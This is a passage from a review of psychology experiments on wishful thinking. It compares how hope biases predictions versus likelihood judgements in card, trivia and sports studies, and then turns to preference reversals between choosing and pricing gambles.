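| 2, cards | 66.7% | 54.0% | 40.7% | 26.0* |
| 2, trivia | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% | 5.6 |
| 3, nearly impossible trivia | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% | 17.5* |
| 3, ordinary trivia | 61.7% | 53.3% | 52.8% | 8.9 |
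| 4, cards, two buttons | 72.3% | 48.2% | 37.7% | 34.6* |
| 4, cards, slider | 54.2% | 51.3% | 46.3% | 7.9 |

An asterisk marks an experiment in which the dollar had a statistically significant effect. The bias persisted without hints from the experimenter, so hints cannot fully explain the earlier results. In the fourth experiment, the format difference was about 27 points and statistically significant.

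In the fifth experiment, 44 people answered twice on the same screen, each time with a slider. They first gave a statistical assessment of which card would come up, and then their hunch or intuition. The instructions told them to be rational and objective about the assessment, and said that their hunches might be similar but did not need to be. There was no reward for accuracy. Averaged over the decks, assessments of the critical card were less than 1 point higher when it won a dollar than when it lost one. Hunches were about 8 points higher, a significant effect.

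### How well the premises hold up

The idea that near-even draws feel arbitrary fits the first experiment well. When five of the ten cards had the critical mark, people predicted it 90% of the time if it won them a dollar and 23% if it lost them one. With three such cards, the figures were 13% and zero. In an even deck, both predictions are equally likely to be right, so predicting the outcome one wants is not a mistake. Predicting the mark when only four cards have it is a mistake, but it costs only 5 cents on average, because the chance of earning the 25 cents falls from 60% to 40%.

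Yet people with no money at stake rarely treated a four-card mark as a free guess. In the first experiment, they predicted it only 3% of the time, compared with 47% when it won a dollar. In the later card experiments, people with no money at stake predicted it 30% and 9% of the time. Perhaps people follow the odds by default and take advantage of the uncertainty only when they have something to hope for. None of the five experiments asked participants how arbitrary their predictions felt.

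In the trivia tests, the dollar affected answers to the nearly impossible questions and had no significant effect on the ordinary ones, as Windschitl and colleagues expected. But the difference between the two effects in the third experiment was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that impossible questions are more open to wishful thinking than ordinary ones.

Windschitl and colleagues argue that the trivia results count against the idea that people use a lower threshold for predicting welcome outcomes, because such a threshold should apply to trivia questions as well as cards. One reply is that a slightly lower threshold would change more predictions for an even deck, where estimates should cluster near 50%, than for trivia, where opinions vary more. This reply is weaker for the four-card decks. Someone who predicts a welcome card at a probability of 40% has lowered her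 threshold by at least 10 points, and a change that large should have affected a fair number of trivia answers too.

The idea that people guess in the direction of their wishes is better supported. The instructions for the hunch scale did not suggest that a hunch should be hopeful, and on average people did not guess pessimistically, as they might have if they feared disappointment. However, the bias appeared only when the card could win a dollar, and a possible loss did not reliably lower hunches. General optimists also did not show much more of the bias. Among the 52 people who made predictions about cards, the correlation between the bias and scores on an optimism questionnaire was only .14.

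Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may also guess in a hopeful direction because they dislike betting against themselves, and so are reluctant to bet on a card that would cost them money. This could affect the first four experiments, because a prediction that earns 25 cents if correct is a small bet. It does not explain the hunches, because nobody was paid for them.

The fourth experiment provides the best support for the claim about continuous scales. People who break ties in favour of what they want could produce a format difference on even decks, but a similar difference appeared on decks with no tie. When four of the ten cards had the critical mark, the desirability effect was 39 points with buttons and 10 with the slider. But the slider differed from the buttons in its labels as well as in the number of possible answers. The labels referred to "equal chances" and certainty,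 which may have led people to think about probability instead of naming a card.

The fifth experiment suggests that the meaning of the question matters, since participants gave both answers on a slider and only their hunches showed a clear bias. A continuous scale is therefore not enough to prevent hope from biasing an answer. Park and colleagues later revised the explanation to focus on what each kind of question seems to ask for. But the experiment can't show how people would normally understand a question about likelihood, because participants were explicitly told to separate hunches from assessments and always gave the assessment first.

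Price forecasts also show a bias on a numerical scale. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed people charts of an asset's past price, paid them for accurately predicting a later price, and gave them a separate award that depended on that later price. People who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices, and paying more for accuracy did not change the size of the bias. However, they were predicting a price rather than judging how likely it was. Here too, the bias was smaller when the charts left less uncertainty.

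Two-way choices can also enlarge biases unrelated to wishes. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, people who saw a run of identical results from a random device with a known 50% chance of each result tended to expect the run to end. This bias was larger when they chose between the two outcomes than when they gave a numerical probability. So hope may be only one of several influences on a prediction when the odds are even.

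### What known odds leave out

In every marked-card experiment, participants know the probability before they answer, so they can easily give an unbiased likelihood judgement. On even decks in the fifth experiment, almost everyone put the assessment marker at the midpoint whatever the card was worth. They may have been reporting a belief unaffected by hope, or repeating what the experimenter had just told them. Bar-Hillel and Budescu's grids and jars are less open to this objection because people had to judge the proportion themselves, although the correct answer was still in front of them.

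Most forecasts outside the laboratory require people to interpret evidence, so wishes can also bias forecasts by affecting that interpretation. Krizan and Windschitl review several relevant experiments. Price (2000) put people into two arbitrary teams for a darts game, let them watch everyone throw once, and asked for the probability that one player would beat another. People rated their own team's players' chances 3 to 10 points higher than the other team did. Klein (1999) offered a prize if a particular competitor won a dot-estimation contest. The prize made people more optimistic only if they had first learned who won the opening trial, which suggests that they interpreted that result hopefully.

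Wanting a side to win does not always have this effect. Krizan and Windschitl had people estimate a teammate's chances in a trivia contest, with money depending on the result. People were too optimistic about easy categories such as fast-food chains and too pessimistic about hard ones such as baroque music, perhaps because they thought mainly about their teammate and forgot that the opponent faced the same questions. Overall, their estimates did not favour their teammate. People were not asked to name the winner in any of these contests, so the results cannot show whether predictions would have been more biased than probability estimates.

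## Sports experiments that give both questions the same number of answers

Park and colleagues tested whether the format difference extends beyond card draws with known odds. They asked about a real basketball game and race, and gave two options both to people judging likelihood and to people making predictions. Windschitl and colleagues had proposed, in their biased-guessing explanation, that the continuous scale causes the difference. If so, the difference should disappear when both questions have two answers.

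### A basketball game with ten seconds left

The participants in the basketball experiment were 269 undergraduates at the University of Iowa. *Behaving Optimistically* (Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues, 2015) had used the same procedure to study how hope affects people's preparations for an uncertain event. A coin flip gave participants a team to hope for, with a candy bar as the prize if that team won. They then watched about six minutes of a close game from a 2010 women's college tournament, chosen because they were unlikely to know the game's result. The video stopped with 10 seconds left, when the white team had the ball and was one point behind.

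About half of the participants then answered a prediction question about which team they thought would win. The others answered "Is it more likely that the red or white team will win?" Each question had two buttons, one for each team.

Among people who made predictions, 76.3% of those hoping for red predicted a red win, against 25.9% of those hoping for white. Among people who judged likelihood, 70.5% and 68.9% said that a red win was more likely. The format difference is therefore about 49 points:

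D(prediction) = 76.3 − 25.9 = 50.4

D(likelihood judgement) = 70.5 − 68.9 = 1.6

F = 50.4 − 1.6 = 48.8

With a sample of this size, the figure has a margin of error of roughly 22 points. Even the low end of that range, about 27 points, would be a large difference.

On the likelihood question, about 70% of each group chose red, so most people apparently thought red was in the better position, whichever team they wanted to win. Careless answering would not explain this result, because if people had clicked at random, about half of each group would have chosen red.

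The 50% threshold applies to both questions, so it does not explain the difference either. In the earlier normal-curve model, with a standard deviation of 10 points, hope would have to shift the average estimate by about 14 points to produce the predictions, but only half a point to produce the likelihood judgements.

Park and colleagues did not preregister this experiment (publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data). They also combined data from two rounds, the second a direct replication of the first. Collecting more data after seeing a borderline result makes researchers more likely to find an effect that isn't there, but that is unlikely to have happened here. *Influence of Expectation Metric on Desirability Bias*, a 2020 conference poster by Park, Windschitl and colleagues, reports the same game with 167 students, presumably the first round, and the difference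 between the formats was already highly significant.

The questions also differed in wording, which might have caused the difference in answers. The prediction question referred to "your prediction", while the likelihood question began impersonally with "Is it" and asked for the participant's "best assessment". Park and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which 53 new participants all made predictions, but the question began "Will the red or white team win?" and asked for their best assessment. Of these participants, 77.3% predicted that their own team would win. In the main experiment, 75.4% of people making predictions forecast a win for their own team, compared with 48.9% of people judging likelihood. Comparing separate samples is weaker than comparing groups within a single experiment. Still, if the wording had caused the original difference, the follow-up figure should have been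 near 49%, and it was 28 points higher.

### A race with a steady leader

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Spartan Race, a long-distance obstacle race. An athlete named Hobie held a small lead over an athlete named Cody throughout. The 331 participants, again Iowa undergraduates, each picked one of two boxes to find out which athlete was theirs, though the researchers had assigned the athletes at random. Participants whose athlete won would next rate pictures such as animal memes, while those whose athlete lost would write about their own experience of losing a competition or an opportunity.

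Participants read short profiles of both men and looked at still images of the race up to the last obstacle. Some then answered "Which competitor will win the race?" and others answered "Which competitor is more likely to win the race?" with two options. A third group answered the "more likely" question on a six-point scale, from Hobie being much more likely to win to Cody being much more likely to win. All three questions used impersonal wording, and none asked for a "best assessment". Park and colleagues dropped 17 people who could not remember which athlete they had been given, leaving 314.

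The table shows how many people forecast a win for the side most participants thought was ahead (red in the basketball game, Hobie in the race). Answers on the six-point scale are split at the midpoint.

| Event and question | Hoping for the side ahead | Hoping for the side behind | Desirability effect (points) | Format difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, prediction | 76.3% | 25.9% | 50.4 | |
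| Basketball, likelihood, two answers | 70.5% | 68.9% | 1.6 | 48.8 |
| Race, prediction | 82.6% | 17.7% | 64.9 | |
| Race, likelihood, two answers | 84.7% | 55.8% | 28.9 | 36.0 |
| Race, likelihood, six-point scale | 84.2% | 60.0% | 24.2 | 40.7 |

Both format differences in the race were statistically significant, and this time Park and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis. Excluding some participants made little difference. In the 2020 poster, which includes all 331 participants, 69.6% forecast a win for their own athlete, compared with 71.8% after the exclusions, and the effect of format was still statistically significant.

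*Desirability Bias* (Biangmano, 2018), an earlier undergraduate thesis at Iowa, found a similar pattern using an endurance race, the same three kinds of question, and a candy bar as the prize. The bias was larger in predictions, and likelihood judgements on a continuous scale showed none. Biangmano later co-authored the published paper, whose supplement reports three further race experiments that broadly agreed with the basketball results.

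### Why the number of answers is not the cause

The results from the race and the basketball game give Park and colleagues two reasons to reject the continuous scale as the cause. Predictions were more biased than likelihood judgments even when both questions had two answers, so the difference between formats does not depend on a difference in scale. Also, people who judged likelihood with two options were not significantly more biased than people who had six.

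The second result is much less certain than the first. The desirability effect in the race was 4.7 points smaller with six options than with two, but the uncertainty is about 25 points either way. A six-point scale might reduce the bias by a useful amount or might increase it. Park and colleagues had expected a reduction. They thought some people might treat a two-answer likelihood question as a request for a prediction, and that a scale would make this misreading less likely. The experiment was too small to rule out such a reduction.

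The six-point scale has no middle answer, so everyone had to favour one athlete in all three formats. The race experiment therefore does not test what happens when people can decline to take a side, but it does show that a two-answer likelihood question is enough to reduce the bias.

### Only supporters of the side behind answered differently

Nearly all of the format difference came from people who wanted the weaker-looking side to win. In the basketball game, 74.1% of the white team's supporters who were asked for a prediction predicted a white win, but only 31.1% of those asked about likelihood said that a white win was more likely. The red team's supporters gave similar answers to both questions.

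Park and colleagues had not expected this, so they preregistered the prediction that the format would affect only Cody's supporters in the race, and the results matched it. Among people assigned to Cody, 82.3% predicted that he would win. When asked who was more likely to win, only 44.2% favoured him with two options and 40.0% on the six-point scale. Among people assigned to Hobie, the share favouring Hobie stayed between 82% and 85% across formats.

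Hobie's supporters could see that he was ahead, so the evidence and their hopes led to the same answer. Cody's supporters had to choose between the evidence and their hopes, and the question they were asked seems to have affected which they chose. A researcher who assigned everyone to support the favourite could therefore find almost no format difference, even among people who would have answered the two questions quite differently if they had wanted the other side to win.

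However, this does not fully explain the numbers, because some people disagreed with the majority about who was ahead. In the basketball game, 29.5% of the red supporters who judged likelihood thought white was more likely to win. Hope should also have affected the predictions of people like them.

A rough calculation shows how large that effect could have been. Among white supporters, the share forecasting red fell from 68.9% when they judged likelihood to 25.9% when they made predictions. If the whole drop came from people who thought red was ahead but predicted white anyway, they made up about 62% of the white supporters who thought red was ahead. If the same proportion of red supporters who thought white was ahead had predicted red anyway, about 89% of red supporters would have predicted a red win, but only 76.3% did. By the same calculation for the race, about 95% of Hobie's supporters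 would have predicted a Hobie win, but 82.6% did.

Each shortfall is close to the limit of what chance could produce, but both are in the same direction. Perhaps people making predictions are somewhat drawn to whoever is behind, regardless of their hopes. This attraction would offset hope among Hobie's supporters and add to it among Cody's. Or hunches may be erratic, so that some people predict against both their own side and the evidence. A group with no team or athlete to hope for would have helped to separate these explanations, but Park and colleagues did not include one. No participant gave both main answers, so the experiments show a difference between groups, not how often one person's two answers would conflict.

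The weaker side also has to be close enough for a hopeful prediction to seem reasonable. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, 2022), 53 students predicted races between toy cars from a blue team and a yellow team. They earned points towards a snack when their own team's car won. When the cars looked evenly matched, students hoping for yellow predicted a yellow win 74.6% of the time, compared with 43.0% for those hoping for blue. When the blue car looked clearly faster, the figures were 9.8% and 2.0%. Students therefore rarely predicted a win for their own car when it looked clearly slower, whereas most supporters of Cody and the white team predicted a win for a contestant who was only slightly behind.

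### Removing the word "more"

The likelihood questions about the basketball game and the race contained the word "more", but the prediction questions did not. "More likely" might remind people that one side's chances rise only as the other's fall, which could make them weigh both sides more carefully. If so, the bias might return in a likelihood question without that word.

For the last experiment, Park and colleagues recruited 334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 146 Iowa undergraduates. They used the same race but assigned everyone to support Cody, because the format had previously affected only his supporters. The table shows how many of the 354 people in the final sample forecast that Cody would win.

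| Question | Answers | Forecast a Cody win |
|---|---|---|
| Which competitor will win? | Two | 66.3% |
| Which competitor is more likely to win? | Two | 41.1% |
| Which competitor is likely to win? | Two | 44.4% |
| Which competitor is likely to win? | Six-point scale | 42.2% |

The prediction figure was significantly higher than each of the others, which did not differ significantly from one another. The word "more" therefore does not explain the earlier results.

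Because everyone hoped for Cody, this experiment cannot measure the desirability effect. Park and colleagues assumed that any difference between the questions reflected hope, but the same difference would appear without hope if prediction questions make people favour whoever is behind. The previous experiment provides some evidence against this explanation, because Hobie's supporters forecast a Cody win about equally often in all three formats (17.4%, 15.3% and 15.8%). If prediction questions made people favour the athlete behind, the first figure should have been higher, unless the supporters' hope for Hobie cancelled out the effect.

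Following preregistered rules, Park and colleagues also excluded 126 of the 480 people they recruited (26%) for forgetting which athlete was theirs or doing badly on questions about the race. But participants answered the memory questions after making their forecasts, so a forecast could have affected who stayed in the sample. For example, someone who had predicted a Hobie win might later misremember Hobie as their own athlete.

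The exclusions could have changed the size of the 25-point gap between the prediction and the two-answer "more likely" question, but they probably did not create it. About the same share of people left each of the four groups, which makes a serious distortion less likely. To cancel the gap, the excluded people would need to have shown a gap of about 70 points in the opposite direction, which is hard to believe.

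Participants predicted a Cody win less often than in the previous experiment (66.3% versus 82.3%), while their likelihood judgements were much the same. Most of the new participants were online workers, who may have cared less about their athlete than students did, but other differences between the samples could also explain the drop.

### What each question seems to ask for

Park and colleagues propose that asking for a prediction and asking about likelihood suggest different tasks. Most events that people predict are partly random, so even a well-founded prediction can be wrong. People may therefore get used to treating hunches as acceptable in predictions. A question about likelihood seems to ask only what the evidence supports. People who feel free to follow a hunch have more opportunity to let their hopes influence their answer, even if both questions have two possible answers.

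Howell and Burnett similarly suggested in 1978 that a probability estimate for a single event draws on what would happen over many repetitions, while a prediction is more open to passing feelings. Park and colleagues agree that asking for a probability draws attention to the evidence, but they don't think this is necessarily because people imagine many repetitions.

To test whether people read the questions differently, Park and colleagues recruited 118 Mechanical Turk workers and kept the 101 who gave sensible answers to an open question in a later task. Participants imagined a coworker asking about a close football game. In one version, the coworker asked which team would win, and in the other, which team was more likely to win. Participants rated what the coworker seemed to want on a scale from 1 (definitely an assessment) to 5 (definitely a hunch).

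The prediction question scored 3.34 on average and the likelihood question 2.88. The difference was small but statistically significant in a one-sided test that Park and colleagues had preregistered. Both averages were close to the midpoint of 3, so participants didn't see one question as clearly a request for a guess and the other as clearly a request for analysis. Each person rated both versions, and the instructions introduced the second as "slightly different", which may have led some people to look for a contrast. The difference was larger among those who rated the prediction question first.

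In a short follow-up, participants read about someone who said that the evidence favoured one team but forecast a win for the other. They found this more sensible when the forecast was a prediction than when it was a statement about which team was more likely to win. This supports the claim that people allow predictions to depart from the evidence, but it doesn't show why predictions depart towards what a person wants.

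The half-point difference in how people read a question is much smaller than the 36-to-49-point difference in the desirability effect. A small change in meaning could have a large effect when hope and evidence conflict, but no experiment measured both people's reading of the question and the desirability effect in the same people. Doing so would show whether those who read a prediction as a request for a hunch are the same people who make hopeful predictions.

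The wording follow-up to the basketball experiment, which rules out one alternative explanation, also gives some reason to doubt the preferred one. If people make hopeful predictions because they think the question invites a hunch, asking for their "best assessment" should have made them less hopeful, yet 77.3% still predicted that their own team would win. Perhaps people paid little attention to the phrase, or the word "will" mattered more.

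The 2020 poster gives a slightly different account, in which prediction questions encourage people to take a stance and likelihood questions encourage them to make an assessment. Taking a stance could mean siding with one's own team, and asking for a best assessment might do little to discourage that. Loyalty is a less natural explanation for the card experiments, where people had money at stake but no team. In those experiments, asking for a hunch did make people's answers more hopeful. Both motives may contribute, and the coworker scenario did not separate them, because participants had no team to support and the scale did not mention loyalty.

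The toy-car races test the idea that randomness makes a prediction feel like a guess. Windschitl and colleagues raced each pair of cars on a smooth track and on a board covered with obstacles. The car that appeared slower won 4.2% of races on the smooth track and 18.0% on the board. Participants recognised that the board made the races more random, but they were not significantly more hopeful about them. Overall, six experiments using two procedures did not support a larger bias for more random events, though one procedure gave some evidence for it. People may feel that any prediction leaves room for a hunch, however random the event is.

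In another experiment in their supplement, Park and colleagues found similar amounts of bias whether people said which side they were more confident would win or which side was more likely to win. They treat this as an early hint that asking about confidence, like asking about likelihood, may produce less bias than asking for a prediction.

### When hope affects the answer

Wanting an outcome could affect a forecast at three stages. A person might look for favourable evidence, interpret the evidence favourably, or choose a favourable answer after assessing the evidence fairly. Park and colleagues think the difference between the formats arises mainly at the last stage.

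Participants watched the game or looked at the race before they saw the forecasting question. Those who would later make predictions and those who would judge likelihood therefore had the same information and no reason to interpret it differently as it arrived. The researchers argue that, because the two groups' forecasts differed, the difference must have arisen after the question appeared.

The question itself may have affected how fairly people weighed the evidence. A supporter of the white team who saw a prediction question might have searched their memory of the game for reasons to expect a white win, while someone asked which team was more likely to win might have searched more evenly. Park and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their design shows that the cause of the difference came after the question was asked, but it does not show whether hope then changed people's view of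 the evidence or only the answer they gave.

The argument also explains only the difference between the formats, and some of the bias in the race must have another source. In the race, people who judged likelihood were still biased by 24 to 29 points, compared with less than 2 in the basketball game. Participants also estimated likelihood in numbers after their main forecast, and hope had a significant effect on these estimates in the race but not in the basketball game. People may have adjusted the numbers to fit the forecast they had just made, so these estimates are not independent evidence.

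Park and colleagues point out that participants in the race experiment knew in advance that they would make a prediction, while those in the basketball experiment did not. This may have led people to interpret the race hopefully from the start. Some may have settled on a prediction before the question appeared and then repeated it when asked about likelihood, which would have made the two formats look more alike than they are. The events differed in many other ways, so the reason for the inconsistency remains uncertain.

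A later experiment found that hope affects predictions at more than one stage. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 147 people grids of squares in two colours and asked them to predict the colour of a randomly selected square. Some colours were more desirable than others. The researchers analysed the predictions with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as adding up noisy evidence until the total reaches the limit for one answer. Such a model can use people's answers and response times to estimate how much evidence an answer requires and how quickly the evidence seems to build up in its favour.

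Hoping for a colour made people need less evidence to predict it and more readily take the evidence as supporting it. The first effect fits the idea that hope affects the choice of an answer, while the second shows that hope can also affect how people interpret evidence. This does not contradict the argument from the order of events, because all of these participants made predictions. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two effects a likelihood question would reduce. People who see many similar grids can also anticipate the question while they look, which participants in the basketball experiment could not do.

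Hope can also affect how people search for evidence, though this may not make their forecasts more biased. *Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 preprint by Strueder, Looi and colleagues, compared people who saw a whole grid with people who had to uncover it themselves. Those who searched tended to look for evidence of the colour they wanted, but their predictions were no more hopeful overall. The bias shrank as they searched more, which seems to have offset the effect of searching selectively.

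Showing some people the forecasting question before the game would test more directly at which stage the format has its effect. If the format can also affect how people watch, the difference between predictions and likelihood judgements should be larger among those who see the question first. Park and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### Replications and later work

Park and colleagues found the format difference in two kinds of event, and again in the supplementary race experiments. But all the evidence comes from one research group, and the main experiments used one basketball game and one race. With so few events, it is hard to know how much the size of the difference depends on the contest. An even closer game might leave more room for hope, or it might make people judging likelihood more hopeful too. Participants also acquired their team or athlete only minutes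 before the forecast and had little at stake, so the experiments provide little evidence about lifelong fans or professional forecasters.

No independent group appears to have published a direct replication. The publication list in Windschitl's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), which runs to August 2025, contains no later paper whose title suggests another comparison of the two questions. Some participants in the first toy-car experiment were asked for likelihood judgements, but the main article analyses only the predictions and leaves those judgements to a supplement.

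The group's later work has mostly examined predictions alone. In *Investigation of motivated forecasting in binary event sequences*, Park (2024) found that people forecasting the next result after a streak expected streaks they liked to continue more than streaks they disliked. When the results came from a random device with unknown odds, this bias shrank as the streak grew longer, perhaps because a longer streak gave people better evidence about the odds. Streak length did not change the bias when people knew the odds were even or when the streak involved athletic performance.

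The closest independent support for the finding that hope affects predictions more than likelihood judgements is Sun and LeBoeuf's low absolute likelihood effect. Like that finding, it suggests that hunches can pull predictions away from likelihood judgements. But the effect does not depend on a wish, so it does not replicate the finding about hope.

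## Choosing and pricing: the same problem in stated preferences

The format of a question also affects what people say they want. A person can compare two gambles by choosing one, or by putting a price on each. If both methods measure the same preference, she should put the higher price on the gamble she chooses. This follows from what economists call procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other.

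### A reversal over 14 dollars

Suppose a woman chooses $14 for certain over a 50% chance of $30. A researcher then asks what certain sum would be worth exactly as much to her as the gamble, and she says $16. Since she presumably prefers $16 to $14, her price implies that she prefers the gamble to $14, which contradicts her choice. The gamble pays $15 on average and people differ in how much they dislike risk, so either answer would be reasonable on its own, and the conflict shows only when the two are compared.

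She may simply have made a mistake in one of them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out a model of how often mistakes would have this result. Let p be the share of people who really prefer the $14, r the chance that someone chooses the option she likes less, and s the chance that her price falls on the wrong side of $14. If mistakes in the two tasks are independent, the share of people who choose the $14 but price the gamble above it is

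p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The first term covers people who prefer the $14 and misprice the gamble, and the second covers people who prefer the gamble and choose wrongly. If p is 70%, r is 10% and s is 20%, the two terms add up to 15%. Another 11% would choose the gamble but price it below $14. So 26% of people would contradict themselves even though nobody's preference had changed.

The two kinds of reversal together make up r + s − 2rs of all answers, whatever p is. This share can't exceed 50% if people are right at least half the time in each task. The first kind outnumbers the second by (2p − 1)(s − r), which is 4 points here. Mistakes therefore produce both kinds equally often if the error rate is the same in both tasks or if preferences are evenly split. Otherwise, mistakes alone can make one kind more common.

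### The P bet and the $ bet

Lichtenstein and Slovic designed pairs of bets to produce reversals in one direction. Each pair had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a larger win. For example, one P bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The matching $ bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both pay about $3.95 on average. The researchers expected people to choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

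Participants first chose a bet from each pair and later priced every bet separately. The last two columns show how often their prices contradicted their choices.

| Experiment | Participants and pairs analysed | Price requested | Stakes | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 students, 6 pairs | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
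| 2 | 66 students, 49 pairs | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 students, 6 pairs | Lowest selling price | Real money | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet. On average, they wanted $3.56 more than the expected value for a $ bet, but 7 cents less for a P bet. Buying prices removed this overpricing in the second experiment, and the expected reversals became less common. Standard utility theory permits some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet reduces what the buyer can gain from it. But the theory rules out reversals with selling prices, where they were more common.

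The third experiment gave students reasons to be careful. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. They then played the bets. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter compared each price with a random counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the counteroffer. Otherwise, he played the bet. A student who overstated his price might have to keep a bet he would rather have sold, while one who understated it might sell a bet for less than it was worth to him.

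Mistakes don't explain these results well. In the first experiment, 46% of all answers were reversals, which is within the 50% limit, but 43% went in the expected direction and only 3% in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that no value of p exactly fitted the results of any of the three experiments. An even split of preferences came closest, but it would have made both kinds of reversal equally common. They also include a transcript of an interview with a student who chose the P bet all three times, yet priced it at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. Careless slips would be unlikely to follow such a regular pattern.

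The effect also appeared outside student samples. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

### Different information in choices and prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different information in the two tasks. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts with the amount she could win, which is already in dollars, and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but usually not by enough. The error is small for a P bet, whose value is close to the prize, but it leaves the price of a $ bet much too high. Someone choosing between two bets can compare their odds directly and has no such starting point.

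The second experiment, whose 49 pairs of bets varied in both prizes and losses, supports this. When the $ bet had the larger possible loss, students chose the P bet 73% of the time, compared with 34% when the P bet had the larger loss. The difference in losses had no comparable effect on the prices they set. As the $ bet's prize increased relative to the P bet's, more students priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of .55 across pairs), but the ratio of the prizes was unrelated to their choices (−.03).

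One student in the third experiment defended his price for a $ bet by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was 7 in 36. He said he had looked at the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

### Comparisons that are hard to make

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that reversals occur because some options are hard to compare. A comparison is easy when one option is better in nearly every respect, and hard when a person must weigh a large advantage against a large disadvantage. In their model, difficulty makes choices between two options noisy without biasing them towards either one. But when people place an option on a list of prices, difficulty pulls their answers towards the middle.

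A P bet is almost a certain sum, so people can easily compare it with cash and price it accurately. A $ bet is harder to compare with cash. If the list runs from zero to the prize, the $ bet's fair price is well below the middle, so the pull toward the middle makes people overprice it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students wrote down prices without a list, so the model applies to them only if they had a similar range in mind.

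In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to answer a repeated choice inconsistently when it involved the hardest tradeoffs than when it involved the easiest. The model also implies that changing the units of the valuation should remove reversals. When participants stated what chance of winning a fixed prize would be as good as the bet, instead of stating a price, reversals disappeared in the aggregate. Reversals between sooner and later payments also disappeared when people valued the payments in units of time.

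These results do not clearly favour difficulty over Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation. If answering in dollars draws attention to prizes, answering in probabilities should draw attention to odds, which would bring valuations closer to choices too. The two explanations are easier to separate using certain-sum valuations, in which people tend to overvalue lotteries with a small chance of winning and undervalue those with a large chance. A pull towards the middle would produce both errors, whereas starting from the prize and adjusting too little would make every price too high.

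### When one task is noisier than the other

Shubatt and Yang assume that people have stable preferences and that pricing distorts them. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, ask how large a gap could arise without distortion. In their model, each person has a fixed value for a gamble and adds random error to it when choosing and when pricing. The errors average zero but may be larger in one task than the other.

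If these errors are also symmetric, someone who prefers $14 to the gamble will choose the $14 more than half the time and price the gamble below $14 more than half the time. These two frequencies can differ. For example, half of a group might prefer the gamble, price it accurately, and choose almost at random, while the other half prefers the $14, chooses accurately, and prices almost at random. About 75% of the group would then choose the $14, but only about 25% would price the gamble below $14. This gap of 50 percentage points is the largest that symmetric errors can produce.

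Earlier researchers usually treated any significant gap between choices and valuations as evidence against stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 experiments from that literature, along with 424 comparisons from two recent studies in which the same people made both choices and valuations. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the experiments and 80% of the comparisons. The table shows how often the data contradict stable preferences under different additional assumptions.

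| Assumption about noise and preferences | Earlier experiments | Recent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Identical noise in both tasks | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise only | 3% | 0% |

Passing these tests is weak evidence of a stable preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment would pass all but the strictest. The students favoured the P bet in 51% of choices and 12% of price comparisons. These figures are on opposite sides of 50%, but 51% is too close to 50% for that to count. Under the assumptions in the second row of the table, the students must have chosen almost at random while pricing much more consistently. Yet 65% never described a preference as "slight", and they reported preferences just as strong when their prices contradicted their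 choices.

O'Donoghue and colleagues could test the recent studies more strongly because they could link each person's choices to her valuations. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected the hypothesis that choices and valuations reflect the same average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of comparisons. But choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half of the groups and less cautious in the rest. Choices between a certain sum and a lottery tended to be more cautious than valuations when the lottery had two outcomes, as in the 14-dollar example, and less cautious when it had three.

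This is a problem for any explanation in which people always price more boldly than they choose, though valuations here include any number that makes two options equally good, not only prices. Some of the rejections may also result from assuming normal distributions instead of from a change in preference, because the valuations were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean. Noise can therefore explain much of what earlier researchers counted as reversals, but it doesn't easily explain the regular overpricing of $ bets.

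### Choosing and thinking about oneself

Sood and Forehand (2005), in *On self-referencing differences in judgment and choice*, offer an explanation that, unlike the others, involves a person's attachment to an option. They propose that people think about themselves more when they choose than when they rate. As Park and colleagues describe the idea, choosing something suggests that one will consume it, so people consider how it relates to them, while a rating can remain an abstract evaluation.

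Park and colleagues see a parallel with their sports experiments, where a person predicting a winner may think slightly more about her loyalty to a team, and what the result would mean for her, than a person judging which team is more likely to win. In a supplementary study, they asked people to imagine that their prediction conflicted with their likelihood judgement. Participants found the conflict less odd when the prediction favoured a team they liked than when it favoured one they disliked or felt neutral about. This suggests that people accept loyalty as a reason for a prediction, but it does not show what they think about while making one.

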